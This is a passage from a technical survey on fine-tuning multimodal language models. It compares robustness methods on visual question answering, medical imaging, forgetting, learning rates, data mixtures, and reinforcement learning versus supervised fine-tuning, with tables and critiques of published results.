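| TextVQA (far) | 14.9 | 42.1 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 49.1 | 43.6 |
| VizWiz (far) | 16.8 | 22.9 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| OK-VQA (far) | 28.6 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| **Far OOD average** | **20.1** | **37.8** | **30.2** | **31.2** | **42.0** | **38.9** |
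| **All nine shifted sets** | **37.2** | **62.6** | **55.0** | **59.3** | **62.2** | **63.6** |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy most on VQA-CE, by 41 points, and least on VizWiz, by 6. Accuracy rose more on familiar questions than on those far from the training data, so the gap between them widened from 34.3 points to 48.5. CLIP showed the same pattern on satellite images, where its accuracy before fine-tuning was also low.

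### Repair methods on PaliGemma

The linear probe, which trains only the output layer, was the least accurate fine-tuning method in every row of the table. LP-FT improved CLIP's accuracy under shift but lowered PaliGemma's, scoring 3.3 points below plain fine-tuning across the nine sets and 10.7 points below on TextVQA. This fits the earlier worked example, in which refitting an already good output layer to narrow data made the model worse.

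FTP, which limits how far each layer can move from its starting weights, lost 4.5 points on VQAv2 and gained 4.2 on the far sets, even though Huang and colleagues had set its constraint as weak as possible. They suggest that the constraint helps on far data, but find it puzzling that the starting model did so poorly there. PaliGemma's pretraining may explain this. According to Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, one of the pretraining tasks was to transcribe all the text in an image. TextVQA depends on this skill and VQAv2 seldom requires it, so a method that keeps the weights closer to the start may preserve more of the skill, though nobody has tested this.

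SPD restrains a layer only when the layer's movement so far points towards higher loss. It scored highest on VQAv2, on the average of the near-shift sets and overall. It beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 0.9 points across the nine sets, but Huang and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between runs. They also used the VQAv2 validation questions to choose each method's settings, so the VQAv2 scores are probably slightly too high.

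### Less data, another model and another training set

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison in three smaller experiments. They fine-tuned all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of VQAv2, LLaVA-7B with LoRA on a tenth of VQAv2, and PaliGemma with LoRA on a tenth of GQA, another collection of questions about photographs. The table shows average accuracy on the same six near sets and three far sets.

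| Method | PaliGemma, all weights: near | far | LLaVA-7B: near | far | PaliGemma, trained on GQA: near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.7 | 20.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.7 | 26.6 | 60.1 | 28.7 | 57.1 | 23.4 |
| Linear probe | 59.6 | 24.2 | | | 39.6 | 14.4 |
| LP-FT | 57.1 | 21.0 | 28.6 | 7.6 | 43.9 | 15.0 |
| FTP | 64.3 | 32.6 | 58.5 | 26.2 | 58.4 | 25.3 |
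| SPD | 63.9 | 32.5 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 57.5 | 24.6 |

Plain fine-tuning again beat the starting model on every test set. FTP and SPD helped more when all the weights could change than with LoRA, adding about 6 points on the far test sets. LoRA already limits how much the weights can change, so these methods may have less to correct.

Training on GQA caused the only clear loss. After a linear probe or LP-FT on GQA, PaliGemma scored lower on both the near and the far sets than it had before training, although its accuracy on GQA rose by 20 points.

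One score from the experiment that fine-tuned all weights looks wrong. PaliGemma scored 95.8% on VQAv2 after training on a tenth of the data, 9.5 points above the LoRA model trained on all of it, but it scored 14 points below that model on the near sets. Huang and colleagues describe the sample as 10% of VQAv2's training and validation sets, so some test questions may have been in the training data.

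### Overlap with the training questions

Many of the near sets reuse VQAv2's own material, which raises the question of how shifted they are. VQA-CP is the clearest case. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built it in three steps:

1. Merge the VQAv2 training and validation questions.
2. Group them by question type and answer, so that "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" joins "What color is the plate?" with the same answer.
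3. Assign each whole group to either a new training set or a new test set.

In VQA-CP, the most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that relies on the most common training answers does poorly. One of the best models of the time scored 59.7% on VQAv2 and 36.3% on VQA-CP.

Huang and colleagues used VQA-CP's test set but trained on VQAv2's original training set. The two overlap because VQA-CP draws its test questions from VQAv2's merged training and validation sets. Training questions make up 67% of that pool, so roughly two thirds of the VQA-CP test questions were probably in PaliGemma's fine-tuning data. The model had also seen many other questions of the same type with the same answers. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) points out the reverse problem, that VQA-CP's training set shares questions with VQAv2's validation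 set.

VQA-CP does not seem to have been a distribution shift in this experiment, because accuracy on VQA-CP and VQAv2 differed by at most 0.4 points for all six models in the first table. The overlap between VQA-CP and the training questions probably did not inflate the scores, since a model that had memorised those questions should have done better on VQA-CP than on VQAv2's unseen validation questions.

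VQA-CE consists of 63,298 of the 214,354 VQAv2 validation questions, chosen because common shortcuts give the wrong answer. Plain fine-tuning scored 86.3% on the full validation set and 71.7% on VQA-CE. If these scores are directly comparable, it scored about 92% on the remaining validation questions. So fine-tuning on VQAv2 left a large weakness on questions from VQAv2 itself, which the overall score does not show.

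Without VQA-CP, the near average still rises from 44.0% to 72.8%. Accuracy also rises on the far sets, whose questions come from other sources, so overlap alone does not explain the main result.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

Huang and colleagues attributed PaliGemma's robustness to fine-tuning it without changing its architecture or training loss. Their GQA experiment shows that this is not sufficient, because the linear probe and LP-FT also kept both and still scored below the starting model.

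A second explanation is that the starting score was artificially low. Huang and colleagues used the pretrained PaliGemma checkpoint, which had no instruction tuning (training on requests paired with suitable replies). Beyer and colleagues say they designed it as a base for fine-tuning, not for convenient use as it is. They say fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to recognise which of its skills a task needs and to follow the task's "output syntax and vocabulary". A model that identifies a sofa but writes "a couch in a living room" scores zero until it learns to answer in one or two words. Learning this would raise scores on every test set with the same scoring rule, shifted or not.

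LLaVA scored 3.3% on VQAv2 before fine-tuning, probably because its answers were in the wrong form. It had already received instruction tuning, which does not guarantee the right kind of answer and may even have encouraged full sentences. PaliGemma started at 54.4%, so it often gave acceptable short answers before fine-tuning, perhaps because its pretraining included questions with English answers. It therefore had less to gain than LLaVA from learning the format.

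Fine-tuning on a tenth of GQA raised PaliGemma's near average by 11.4 points, though the model saw no VQAv2 questions. Fine-tuning on a tenth of VQAv2 raised it by 15.0 points, so most of the benefit of a small VQAv2 sample seems to come from learning to answer visual questions in general, including the format. Fine-tuning on the full VQAv2 training set raised it by 29.4 points. Format alone is unlikely to account for the extra gain, because Beyer and colleagues report that a model learns a task's format from few examples, and a tenth of VQAv2 already contains about 44,000 questions. These comparisons are loose, since one of the three runs trained all the weights and the other two used LoRA.

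A cleaner test would score the starting model's answers regardless of format, for example by having another model judge whether "a couch in a living room" is right. Without such a test, the rise from 20.1% to 37.8% on the far sets shows that fine-tuning made PaliGemma more useful on those questions, but not that the model kept all its earlier abilities.

### Question shifts and attention

To measure how far a test example lies from the training data, Huang and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance:

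$$S(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the example's feature vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training examples' vectors. A difference from the mean counts for more in directions where the training examples vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and an example lies 3 units from the mean in both. Its distance is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2$, and nearly all of it comes from the feature that varies less.

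They computed three distances per example from PaliGemma's last layer: one for the image with the question hidden, one for the question with the image hidden, and one for both together (the joint distance). Test sets with larger average distances had lower accuracy. For the plainly fine-tuned model, the correlation was −0.74 for images, −0.63 for questions and −0.78 for the joint distance. These correlations are based on only about ten test sets, and CV-VQA is an exception to the pattern, since it had the smallest distance but the model scored 17 points lower on it than on VQAv2. The size of a shift also did not predict the drop in performance well in Guan and Zhou's pathology study.

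Of the examples with an unusually large joint distance, 46% had an unusual question and an ordinary image, 10% had an ordinary question and an unusual image, and 15% were unusual in both. In the other 30%, neither the question nor the image was unusual on its own. These proportions depend on the cut-offs Huang and colleagues chose and on the test sets. Only VizWiz has images that differ much from VQAv2's, while the questions in the far sets are quite different, such as what a knot in a tie is called.

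Results on the same test sets before and after fine-tuning give better evidence that questions matter more. Huang and colleagues correlated each example's image distance and question distance with its joint distance. The two correlations were almost equal in the starting model, but the question correlation was higher after every kind of fine-tuning, as the table shows. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 seems to make the model's combined representation depend more on the wording of the question.

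| Method | Image–joint correlation | Question–joint correlation | Attention ratio, image tokens | Attention ratio, question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 2.37 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.89 |
| Linear probe | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 2.10 |
| LP-FT | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 2.39 |
| FTP | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 2.72 |
| SPD | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.93 |

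The table only partly supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that more robust methods have lower correlations. The linear probe and LP-FT have the highest question correlations and the lowest accuracy under shift, but FTP, the best method on far data, has higher correlations than plain fine-tuning in both columns.

The last two columns concern attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from others. For a token $t$, the ratio is

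$$\mathrm{MI}(t) = \frac{\sum_j A(t, q_j)}{\sum_i A(t, v_i)}$$

where $A(t, q_j)$ is the attention that $t$ pays to question token $q_j$ and $A(t, v_i)$ the attention it pays to image token $v_i$. A ratio above 1 means that the token draws more on the question than on the image. PaliGemma allows image tokens to attend to the question as well, so the ratio exists for both kinds of token.

Image tokens attended mostly to the image, and question tokens mostly to the question. On unusual examples, question tokens attended more to the image. In the plainly fine-tuned model, the ratio of their attention to the question to their attention to the image fell from 1.90 to 1.42. Huang and colleagues read this as a possible sign of shortcuts, in which the model answers familiar questions largely from the text. But the ratio also fell in the model before fine-tuning, from 2.37 to 1.93, so fine-tuning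 did not create the pattern.

Huang and colleagues also propose that a model is more robust to shift if each kind of token attends mainly to its own kind, because SPD had the lowest ratio for image tokens and FTP the highest for question tokens. But FTP should then also have a low ratio for image tokens, and it has one of the highest. These are correlations across six models, and they did not change a model's attention to see whether its accuracy changed. The correlations are a reason to run experiments, but they can't explain why FTP and SPD did well.

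### Medical images

In medicine, the evidence is more mixed. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-Med 1.5, already trained on medical data, and its general-purpose counterpart, LLaVA 1.6. They held back one kind of image, question or patient from each training set and used it as the shifted test set. The language model Gemma graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against those of five people.

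The table shows accuracy in percent on held-out multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuned models used LoRA, and all scored at least 80% on in-distribution questions.

| Held back from training | LLaVA-Med, untuned | LLaVA-Med, LoRA | LLaVA 1.6, untuned | LLaVA 1.6, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (trained on CT and MRI) | 31 | 45 | 75 | 68 |
| Questions about organ size | 71 | 39 | 41 | 69 |
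| Images of legs | 40 | 77 | 46 | 74 |
| Questions about the organ system | 38 | 74 | 70 | 31 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy in five of the eight cases and lowered it in three. The organ-size result means little because that test had only 56 questions and, judging by the published scores, about 17 of them offered fixed options. The most consistent decline in the study was on open questions from the organ-system test, which had 237 questions in total. Gemma rated these answers from one to five stars, where one means wrong. LLaVA-Med's average fell from 2.32 to between 1.25 and 1.98 across four fine-tuning methods, and LLaVA 1.6's fell from 1.90 to between 1.31 and 1.69.

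Full fine-tuning did worst on this shift. Both models scored 8% on the questions with fixed options, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. The models had probably learned to give answers that suited the other question types.

Testing on other patient groups caused no such loss. After full fine-tuning on chest X-rays of white patients, LLaVA-Med scored 73% on new questions about white patients and 78% on questions about other patients, up from about 50% for both before fine-tuning. Across the whole study, robustness depended more on the type of shift than on the fine-tuning method.

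Kahl and colleagues also trained LLaVA-Med without the images, to see how much it could learn from the questions alone. With LoRA, it scored 70% on the leg questions without images and 77% with them. On X-rays, it scored 47% without images and 45% with them. So most of the improvement on leg images came from learning which answers usually go with which questions, rather than from robustness to a new body part. *FRAMES-VQA* does not include this baseline.

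Two other studies bear on whether fine-tuning teaches a model new knowledge or better ways to express what it knows. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict the answers to medical questions from a model's internal features. Untuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered 59.8% of pathology questions correctly in words, while the classifier got 86.2% right using the same model's features. They then fine-tuned two models on each dataset. On the pathology questions, most of which need only a yes or no, the written answers became about as accurate as the classifier. On two radiology datasets the classifier was still more accurate, scoring 84.7% against 79.5% on one and 70.3% against 59.5% on the other.

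This supports the view that much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from better expression of knowledge the model already has, though the classifier had learned from up to 1,000 labelled examples and the test data were not shifted. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) compares general models with their medically fine-tuned versions and likewise finds that small changes in the prompt greatly change accuracy. Medical fine-tuning helped only on simpler diagnostic tasks, and accuracy was often close to chance on tasks that need clinical knowledge.

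Fine-tuned medical models can also fail on damaged images. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune MedGemma, Google's medical multimodal LLM, to draw a box around a structure in a scan. The fine-tuned model succeeded on 65.4% of clean images but 22.3% of images with added noise, blur or scanner artefacts. Without fine-tuning, MedGemma lost only 3.1 points when it answered questions about damaged images. Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more accurate on a task but less robust.

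The two tasks are too different to support this conclusion. A box has to overlap the correct one by at least half, so a small error in position can turn a success into a failure, whereas a model can still choose the right multiple-choice answer when the image is blurred. The study also has no score for MedGemma drawing boxes without fine-tuning. General-purpose models that had not trained on the task scored 0 to 10% on clean images, less than the fine-tuned MedGemma scored on damaged ones.

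## Learning rate, data mixture and training signal in multimodal LLMs

Fine-tuning on visual questions raised PaliGemma's accuracy on every shifted test set, but all of those sets required the same sort of short answer as the training data. A model can improve on such tests while losing the ability to answer anything else. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test for this loss. It fine-tuned LLaVA on one of four image datasets at a time: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 10 and 100 classes), and miniImageNet (100 ImageNet classes). The training answers were short sentences such as "The object is a(n) airplane."

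The model then had to classify images from all four datasets. Each question listed the permitted labels, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 checked whether the answer matched the correct one. After LoRA fine-tuning on digits, LLaVA answered "The airplane is 8" when given a picture of an airplane and a list of ten permitted objects.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7B model after one epoch. Zhai and colleagues trained either the projector alone or the projector and a LoRA adapter on the language model.

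| Fine-tuned on | Part trained | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| MNIST | Projector | 97.2 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projector | 20.5 | 90.5 | 47.3 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Projector | 26.2 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 33.9 |
| miniImageNet | Projector | 0.7 | 49.5 | 38.1 | 68.7 |
| MNIST | Projector and LoRA | 98.5 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
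| CIFAR-10 | Projector and LoRA | 0.0 | 89.9 | 0.4 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Projector and LoRA | 0.0 | 3.3 | 84.5 | 13.2 |
| miniImageNet | Projector and LoRA | 0.0 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 88.8 |

Training the projector on one colour dataset mostly improved accuracy on the others at first, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to a better match between image features and text. More training reversed some of the gains. The model scored 64.5% on CIFAR-10 after one epoch on CIFAR-100, but 31.5% after three. Training on digits immediately hurt accuracy on the other three datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that varied training data protect a model from such losses. With LoRA, accuracy on nearly every other dataset collapsed within the first epoch.

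Part of this collapse came from the form of the answers. Zhai and colleagues also scored them by using CLIP's text encoder to pick the permitted label closest in meaning, so "The airplane is 8." counted as "airplane". With this scoring, three epochs of LoRA training on digits lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.1% to 62.0%, compared with a drop from 56.7% to 7.0% when GPT-3.5 graded the same answers.

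The scoring rule matters less for the model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which scored 3.1% on CIFAR-100 by one rule and 6.1% by the other. It kept applying CIFAR-10 labels to similar-looking objects. In miniImageNet, it called 95% of the French bulldogs "dog" and 75% of the aircraft carriers "ship". It had evidently recognised much of what the pictures showed but ignored the list of options in the question.

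Zhai and colleagues explain forgetting by minority collapse, a theorem about classifiers trained on unbalanced classes. Let $w_k$ be the output layer's weight vector for class $k$. As the ratio of examples in common classes to examples in rare ones goes to infinity, $w_k - w_{k'} \to 0$ for any two rare classes, and the classifier can no longer tell them apart. A class missing from the fine-tuning data is the extreme case. They extend the argument to tokens that the fine-tuning data lack, but the answer "The airplane is 8." fits this poorly, because the model produced the word "airplane" for the right picture even though no MNIST answer contains it.

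### Learning rate

The view that fine-tuning badly damages multimodal LLMs became common. *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), for example, describes forgetting of generic knowledge as a severe problem when people adapt these models to their own tasks. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li and colleagues argue that most of the damage comes from the training recipe.

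They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on one four-option question for each ImageNet training photograph, always worded "What is the class of this image?" To make the questions harder, they drew the three wrong options at random from the five incorrect labels that CLIP matched most closely to the photograph. They trained for one pass through the data, about 80,000 steps of 16 questions each. They then tested the model on familiar and new images, each with familiar and new questions.

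| | Familiar question | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar images** | ImageNet's validation set and ImageNet-V2 | ImageWikiQA, on background knowledge about objects in ImageNet |
| **New images** | Flowers, cars and common objects from three other datasets | MMMU (college-level exam questions) and VMCBench (general multiple-choice questions) |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 80.1% on ImageNet, 86.8% on new images with the familiar question and 61.8% on new images with new questions. The next table shows ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, in percent, and the change on the two new-image tests, in percentage points.

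| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet | New images, familiar question | New images, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights | 10⁻⁵ | 91.6 | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model, all weights | 10⁻⁶ | 91.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Language model, LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 91.1 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Vision encoder | 10⁻⁵ | 91.1 | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Vision encoder | 10⁻⁶ | 91.0 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Projector | 10⁻⁵ | 89.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
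| Projector | 10⁻⁶ | 86.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The published heading of the fourth column, new questions about familiar images, looks like a mistake, so the heading here differs. For the language model at 10⁻⁶, the column shows a gain of 1.06 points, but Li and colleagues write that the same model lost 10.4 points on new questions about familiar images. They also report that its accuracy on new images with the familiar question rose from 86.80% to 87.87%, which matches the column to within rounding.

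At the higher learning rate, accuracy on new images with new questions fell from 61.8% to 28.2%, little better than guessing among four options. Lowering the rate tenfold avoided nearly all of that loss and reduced ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points. With CLIP, by contrast, a higher learning rate raised ImageNet accuracy by several points but lowered accuracy under shift. LoRA tolerated a rate of 10⁻⁴, probably because a low-rank correction limits how the weights can change.

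The same recipe worked on two other models. With the language model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 83.2% to 92.7% on the ImageNet questions, with no change on new images with new questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 65.5% to 91.4% and lost 3.7 points on new images with new questions.

Li and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on two specialised image collections. On microscope images of white blood cells, accuracy rose from 18.2%, about what guessing among six options would give, to 84.3%. On instruments in frames from videos of pituitary surgery, it rose from 25.6% to 51.3%. In both cases, accuracy on general questions fell by less than a percentage point. The model therefore learned each specialised task without losing its general skills, but these experiments do not show whether it would recognise blood cells from a different microscope.

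The tests also do not test for the failure that Zhai and colleagues found. Every question in all four groups asks for a single option letter, as the training questions did, so a model that could no longer answer in any other form would score just as well. In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested the reverse change, from open answers to option letters. After they fine-tuned the model for 80,000 steps on PathVQA, a set of open-ended pathology questions, its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 45.0% on MMMU's validation questions and from 75.2% to 74.2% on VMCBench.

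### New questions about familiar images

A low learning rate did not preserve every ability. Zhang, Unell and colleagues built ImageWikiQA in 2024 to test knowledge about ImageNet objects, such as an animal's habitat or a tool's purpose. The model's accuracy on it fell from 53.4% to 43.0% when the language model was trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Li and colleagues report that LoRA did not prevent the drop either.

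They suspected that the model had learned to pick the class name regardless of the question, so they replaced one wrong option in each question with the correct name of the object. If the photograph showed a beaver and the question was where the animal lives, one option would be "beaver". The starting model's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 42.1%. The fine-tuned model's fell from 43.0% to 5.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose the class name much more often than before.

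The training loss shows how this can happen. Every training question has the same wording, $q_0$, so fine-tuning minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, q_0)\right]$$

over images $x$ and answers $y$. A model that reads the question and a model that ignores it can reach exactly the same loss.

Li and colleagues call the problem task-specific overfitting and argue that the model ignores the question but has not lost the knowledge needed to answer it. The results with the trap option support the first claim. They are weaker evidence for the second, because the model also lost 10 points on the original questions, which had no class name added as a trap. Li and colleagues added class names only to questions about ImageNet-like photographs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model has the same habit with other kinds of image.

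### Mixing in general instruction data

If an unvarying question causes the problem, then training on varied questions should prevent it. A mixed training set with a share $r$ of general examples has the loss

$$(1-r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$$

and the second term penalises a model that ignores the question. Zhang, Unell and colleagues had already found that LLaVA scored much better on ImageWikiQA if they mixed its original instruction data into the ImageNet training. Li and colleagues tested which data the mixture needs. They kept the training at 80,000 steps and gave half of each run to one of three other datasets:

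- **Flowers102**, with the familiar classification question about pictures of flowers, helped only slightly.
- **OCR-VQA**, with questions about text in images, helped more.
- **LLaVA-665K**, the varied instruction data used to train LLaVA, helped most.

The first dataset, which changes the images but keeps the question, was the least useful. The other two vary the questions without adding ImageNet photographs, so the repair does not require new questions about the training images. Li and colleagues also compared these runs with training on half the ImageNet data alone, which separates the effect of adding general data from that of removing ImageNet data.

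They then varied the share of LLaVA-665K from 0 to 70%. Accuracy on ImageWikiQA improved markedly up to a share of 50%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point of the result of training on ImageNet alone. Raising the share to 70% brought no further gain. General instruction data keep a multimodal LLM responsive to its questions but do not guarantee better accuracy when the images shift. Andreassen and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining images did not improve the effective robustness of a small image classifier.

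A large amount of training data does not make up for a lack of variety. Wen, Staub and Singla (2026), in *TURTLEAI*, tested whether models can write a short program that reproduces a drawing, using exercises from a website where schoolchildren learn to code. They used language models to generate 738,126 synthetic examples from 10 initial ones. Fine-tuning on the synthetic examples improved Qwen2-VL-72B by about 20% on the real exercises. Performance remained low on hand-drawn versions of the same exercises, which had the same correct programs and differed only in appearance.

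### Several tasks in a row

People often adapt a model more than once. Following a benchmark for sequential fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on satellite images, then pathology, driving scenes, school science and stock charts. They tried two simple methods. One trains a LoRA adapter for each task and merges it into the weights before the next task, and the other trains the model's own weights on every task at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

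The table shows accuracy averaged over all five tasks after training on the last one. In the last column, training on each new task also included 20 stored examples from each earlier task.

| Method | No stored examples | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| LoRA, as reported by the benchmark's creators | 28.5 | 29.8 |
| O-LoRA | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| L2P | 50.6 | 55.0 |
| MR-LoRA | | 67.3 |
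| LoRA, merged after each task | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| Full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶ | 66.9 | 67.2 |

O-LoRA, L2P and MR-LoRA are designed to prevent forgetting, either by choosing among separately trained modules or by restricting each new one. The simple recipes matched the best of these methods when stored examples were available and did far better than the others when no examples were stored. Hospitals may not be able to keep old patients' data for this purpose, so the results without stored examples (middle column) matter in practice.

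The two LoRA rows are hard to reconcile because both methods train low-rank corrections on one task after another, yet one scores 37 points higher in both columns. Li and colleagues took the lower figures from the paper that introduced the benchmark. They say they followed that paper's recipe, but differences in training could explain part of the gap.

### Reinforcement learning instead of reference answers

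All of these models learned from reference answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over answers to the question $x$ and $r$ is the score. RL can reward any correct answer, whereas SFT also trains the model to reproduce the reference's wording.

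*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In the first task, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the shifted test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the second task, the model follows written directions through a city. In training it answered with compass directions, while the shifted test required turns such as "left" and "slightly right". Each task had a text version and an image version.

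The table gives results under the changed rule, as the percentage of card problems solved and the percentage of navigation steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. The near-zero results for navigation probably have the same cause as LLaVA's old labels, because a model that keeps answering "northeast" when the options are "left" and "right" gets every step wrong. RL also generalized better than SFT when Chu and colleagues changed the images, training on black cards and testing on red ones, or training on routes in one place and testing elsewhere. On an existing navigation benchmark, their method reached 77.8%, up from a previous best of 44.0%.

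The title overstates the contrast. Chu and colleagues ran RL on a model that had already received SFT, which they found it needed to answer in a stable format. A verifier program also checked each of the RL model's answers and returned a comment so that the model could try again. They increased the computation for each method separately, without matching it. Even with these advantages, the RL model solved only about one card problem in seven under the new rule.

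### Redrawn diagrams and robots

Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, tested a different kind of shift with 926 geometry problems. From each problem's formal description, they drew a new diagram and six altered ones with the same correct answer, for example by flipping the diagram, renaming the points or adding extra lines. They measured accuracy, and also consistency, which is the share of diagram pairs for the same problem on which the model gives the same answer.

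The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two models that other groups had made from it by RL on problems with images.

| Model | Original diagram | Redrawn | Average of six altered | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 31.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 37.6 | 35.7 | 32.5 | 37.3 |
| ShareVL-R1-7B | 36.7 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

Accuracy also rose, by about 4 and 5 points on the altered diagrams and by 2 to 3 on the others, which matters because a model can be consistent by repeating the same wrong answer. SFT on worked solutions with images lowered consistency. R1-Onevision-7B, built from the same Qwen model, scored 29.8% on the redrawn diagrams, below Qwen's 33.2%. It scored 35.4% on the original diagrams, slightly above Qwen, so a benchmark that reuses textbook diagrams would have shown a small improvement.

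Chung and colleagues compared published models that differ in training data and settings as well as training method, so they caution that they cannot attribute the differences in results to RL alone. The SFT models may have had worse data. The worked solutions used to train one of them averaged 822 tokens, compared with 8,208 in a text-only mathematics collection, which suggests that they required much less reasoning.

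In robotics, a weak baseline also explains part of a published gap between RL and SFT. An earlier study of VLA models reported success rates of about 75% for RL and 55% for SFT in unfamiliar scenes. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports new runs of both methods, in which an SFT model trained with early stopping did noticeably better than the published one but still clearly worse than RL.

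### Which examples the model learns from

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that much of RL's advantage comes from the examples it learns from. They studied GRPO, a common RL algorithm, which samples several answers to each question and compares them. If the rewards for one question have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, answer $k$ receives the advantage

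$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets six right, with a reward of 1 for each. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model almost nothing. SFT learns from every example, including those that the model always gets wrong.

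To test whether the difficulty of training examples matters, Lu and colleagues sorted them by the model's eight answers to each one. Examples were easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then trained on equal numbers of each kind for 100 steps, using SFT with LoRA and 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

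| Training examples | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

In the 7B model, hard and medium examples raised ImageNet accuracy equally, but the hard ones lowered accuracy by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R and 6.2 on ImageNet-A. The 3B model lost 9.3 and 5.0 points. The effect was much weaker when the task was to draw a box around an object described in words. On that task, hard examples changed the 7B model's accuracy on the two shifted sets by less than a point and lowered the 3B model's by 1.3 and 3.5 points.

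The learning-rate results suggest one reason. A hard example is one whose reference answer the model gives a low probability, so it produces a large error and changes the weights more, as a high learning rate does. Label quality could also matter. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so their hard group probably includes pictures that the model named with a synonym and pictures with several objects, which are common in ImageNet.

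Their method, DC-SFT, removes the hard examples and runs ordinary SFT on the rest. They report that it beat both SFT on all the data and GRPO on shifted data, with less computation than GRPO. The filtering still requires some of the computation used in RL, because the model has to answer every training question eight times, but this is done only once. The GRPO runs also included a penalty for deviating from the starting model's outputs. This makes the result more notable, since GRPO did worse even with the kind of constraint that helps CLIP.

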